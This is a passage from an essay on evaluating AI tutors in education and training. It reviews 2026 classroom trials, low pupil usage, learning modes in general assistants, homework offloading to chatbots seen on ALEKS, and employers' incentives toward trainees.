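*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in Hamilton County, Tennessee, in which more than 6,000 middle-school pupils practised maths in class on software the researchers had built. The researchers randomly gave some pupils an AI tutor that walked them through mistakes without giving them the answers. Separately, they required some pupils to get three questions right in a row before moving on. All the pupils took a short test about a week later.

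Among pupils with the three-in-a-row rule, those who also had the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the first type of exercise they had practised. They did no better on the same type of exercise from a topic they hadn't practised, which suggests that the gain came from the tutor rather than from a difference in ability. But the gain was only marginally significant, and according to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, it came mainly from the easiest questions. The pupils had used the software for one 50-minute session.

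A district that judged the software by its records of completed exercises would have kept the rule and dropped the AI tutor, although the only sign of lasting benefit came from using them together. The rule alone raised the share of pupils who reached three correct answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points but brought no clear improvement a week later. The tutor slowed pupils down, so they completed about one fewer question in the first exercise.

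Large buyers can run this kind of test much more easily than students. By the formula given earlier, detecting a difference between 60.7% and 66.2% takes about 1,200 answers in each condition. A student who tested herself on ten problems a week would need 120 weeks per condition. A district with 2,400 pupils could get that many answers by randomly assigning half of them to each tool and asking every pupil one question. In practice the district would want more questions and more pupils, but it could still have a useful answer within a term.

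### Tutors that pupils rarely use

Choosing a good AI tutor achieves little for a school if pupils don't use it. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of an AI reading tutor in two school districts, one after school and the other during the school day. The trials compared children who used the platform on their own with children who also had a human tutor to encourage them. Both groups were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week.

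Among the children working independently, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used the tutor. Average use, including children who never opened it, was about 2 minutes a week in the first district and 5 in the second. The platform's provider says benefits typically begin at 30 minutes a week. Human encouragement added about 1 minute a week in the first district and 4 in the second, with no detectable improvement in reading. Robinson told the education news site Chalkbeat, in *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), that usage never came close to the amount needed to find out whether the tutor works.

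A district can easily see low use, but its effect on learning is harder to judge because the children who used the tutor were already stronger pupils on average. A district that compared users with non-users would credit the tutor with some of that existing difference. In LA School Report, a spokesperson for one district says that children who used an AI tool for the recommended number of minutes made progress in phonics. The tool may have helped them, or children who follow such recommendations may tend to make progress anyway.

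Building the tutor into compulsory lessons removes some of these obstacles. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) is a two-year study of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning organisation Khan Academy, asks guiding questions and withholds answers. Within each school, the study randomly assigned some grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades continued with their usual remedial teaching, which included other maths software.

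The programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as earlier research would predict from Khan Academy exercises without AI. Nearly all pupils (96%) tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat reports that many pupils sent off-topic messages or tried to get it to give them the answer.

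In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded the organisation that sells the programme, emphasises a larger figure from the same study. That figure, 0.14 standard deviations, is the implied effect of a full year of active participation. Neither estimate separates the AI tutor from the exercises, so a district might misread them and renew the tutor because of gains that ordinary practice produced. The whole programme may still be worth buying at about $15 per pupil per year.

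Because pupils weren't seeking Khanmigo's help, Khan Academy redesigned it in 2026 to start automatically during practice. The company corrected a product used in schools, but it was responding to how often pupils used the tutor rather than how much they learned. A less scrupulous company could have increased use by letting the tutor give answers.

### Learning modes in general assistants

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also added learning modes to their general assistants. In these modes, the assistant guides students with questions instead of completing the work. A university can recommend such a mode or license an assistant with it switched on. But a student with her own account can usually leave the mode at any time, so she faces a choice like the one in the chess study, between thinking and pressing the button.

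Students in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues couldn't switch off the limits on the tutor that gave only hints. Khanmigo's records suggest what may happen when pupils can choose whether to ask for guidance. The Khanmigo pupils were below grade level in maths and their sessions were compulsory, so students who choose to turn on a learning mode are likely to use it better than they did, but those students also least need a university to choose for them.

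A university judging a learning mode would need to know how many students turn it on, how long they stay in it, and how they later perform alone compared with similar students who were never offered it. The number of people who have tried the mode would be as uninformative as the 96% figure for people who tried Khanmigo.

### Taking the work to another assistant

A school that buys an excellent tutor still can't stop pupils from pasting their homework into an ordinary assistant. Rismanchian and colleagues found signs of this on ALEKS, a maths platform. College students spent less time studying word problems there after ChatGPT appeared. The drop relative to graph problems was 31% among high-school students, slightly larger than among college students, but only 9% among middle-school students. Fifth graders showed no detectable change.

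On the placement tests that more than 400 American colleges use to assign students to maths courses, the time students spent answering word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems when they were unsupervised, but didn't change when they were supervised. If students had become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker in both settings.

ALEKS itself had added no generative AI help in that period, so whatever changed came from outside the product that the colleges and schools had chosen. The change also made its reports on students less reliable, because ALEKS estimates what a student knows from her answers. If she copies them from a chatbot, ALEKS may report that she has mastered a topic she can't do alone, and her teacher may move her on to the next one.

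The researchers measured study time for different students than the ones who took the placement tests. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, though the findings are not favorable to its product. They also warn that AI systems that can operate a browser may soon be able to solve the graph problems too. If some students already use AI for those problems, the comparison understates how much of their work they give to AI.

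The difference between age groups suggests that buyers have more control over younger children, who do less unsupervised work. By high school, a tutor's benefits depend on how much of their work students do with other tools. Suppose a student's exam mark rises by 4 points if she does all her homework with a purchased tutor, falls by 6 if she does it all with a general assistant, and stays the same if she does it all alone. Suppose also that each tool's effect is proportional to the share of her homework she does with it.

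| | Share done with purchased tutor | Share done with general assistant | Effect on exam mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tutor, some outside help | 0% | 40% | −2.4 |
| Tutor, same outside help | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Tutor that drives her away | 30% | 70% | −3.0 |

In the middle row, buying the tutor is worthwhile even though the student does no better than she would have without AI. In the last row, the tutor's questions annoy her so much that she takes more of her work to the general assistant, and the school would have done better not to buy the tutor. A trial in a supervised classroom would show the tutor's 4-point benefit but not her increased use of the general assistant.

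Schools can try to regain control over how students use AI. Stateline reports that Chicago's public schools have begun blocking unapproved AI products on their network, but the block doesn't cover a pupil's phone at home. More supervised exams would show what students can do alone and give them a reason to practise. But Rismanchian and colleagues note that supervising everything would be expensive, especially for poorer institutions, and they suggest setting more tasks that are hard to hand to a chatbot. Exams may also not be enough to change habits, since the 26,000 students who had closed-book exams every month kept falling behind on average.

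### How far employers resemble schools

Employers also choose software for other people, and they usually have more control over its use than schools do. A company can decide which assistants run on its computers, record how staff use them, and forbid staff to paste confidential figures into anything else. But it normally buys an assistant to get work done. For the sales manager's reports, that suits both her and the company, and neither needs to measure what she has learned.

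An employer's interests can diverge from those of a trainee. Suppose that teaching a junior analyst to write formulas would be worth 10 points to whichever firm employs her later, while letting her use the assistant's finished formulas is worth 6 points to her present firm now. If she is certain to stay, the firm should teach her. If there is an even chance that she will leave, teaching her is worth only 5 points to the firm on average, so it will prefer the finished formulas. The firm would have to be more than 60% confident of keeping her to prefer teaching. She might accept lower pay in return for training, as apprentices traditionally have, but only if she realises that the assistant is keeping her from learning the skill.

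Most employers also see only what staff produce with the assistant's help, so a trainee who is learning and one who is copying may look equally competent. The exceptions are employers for whom discovering a lack of skill too late could cause serious harm. An airline, for example, tests its pilots in a simulator on how they respond when the automatic systems fail.
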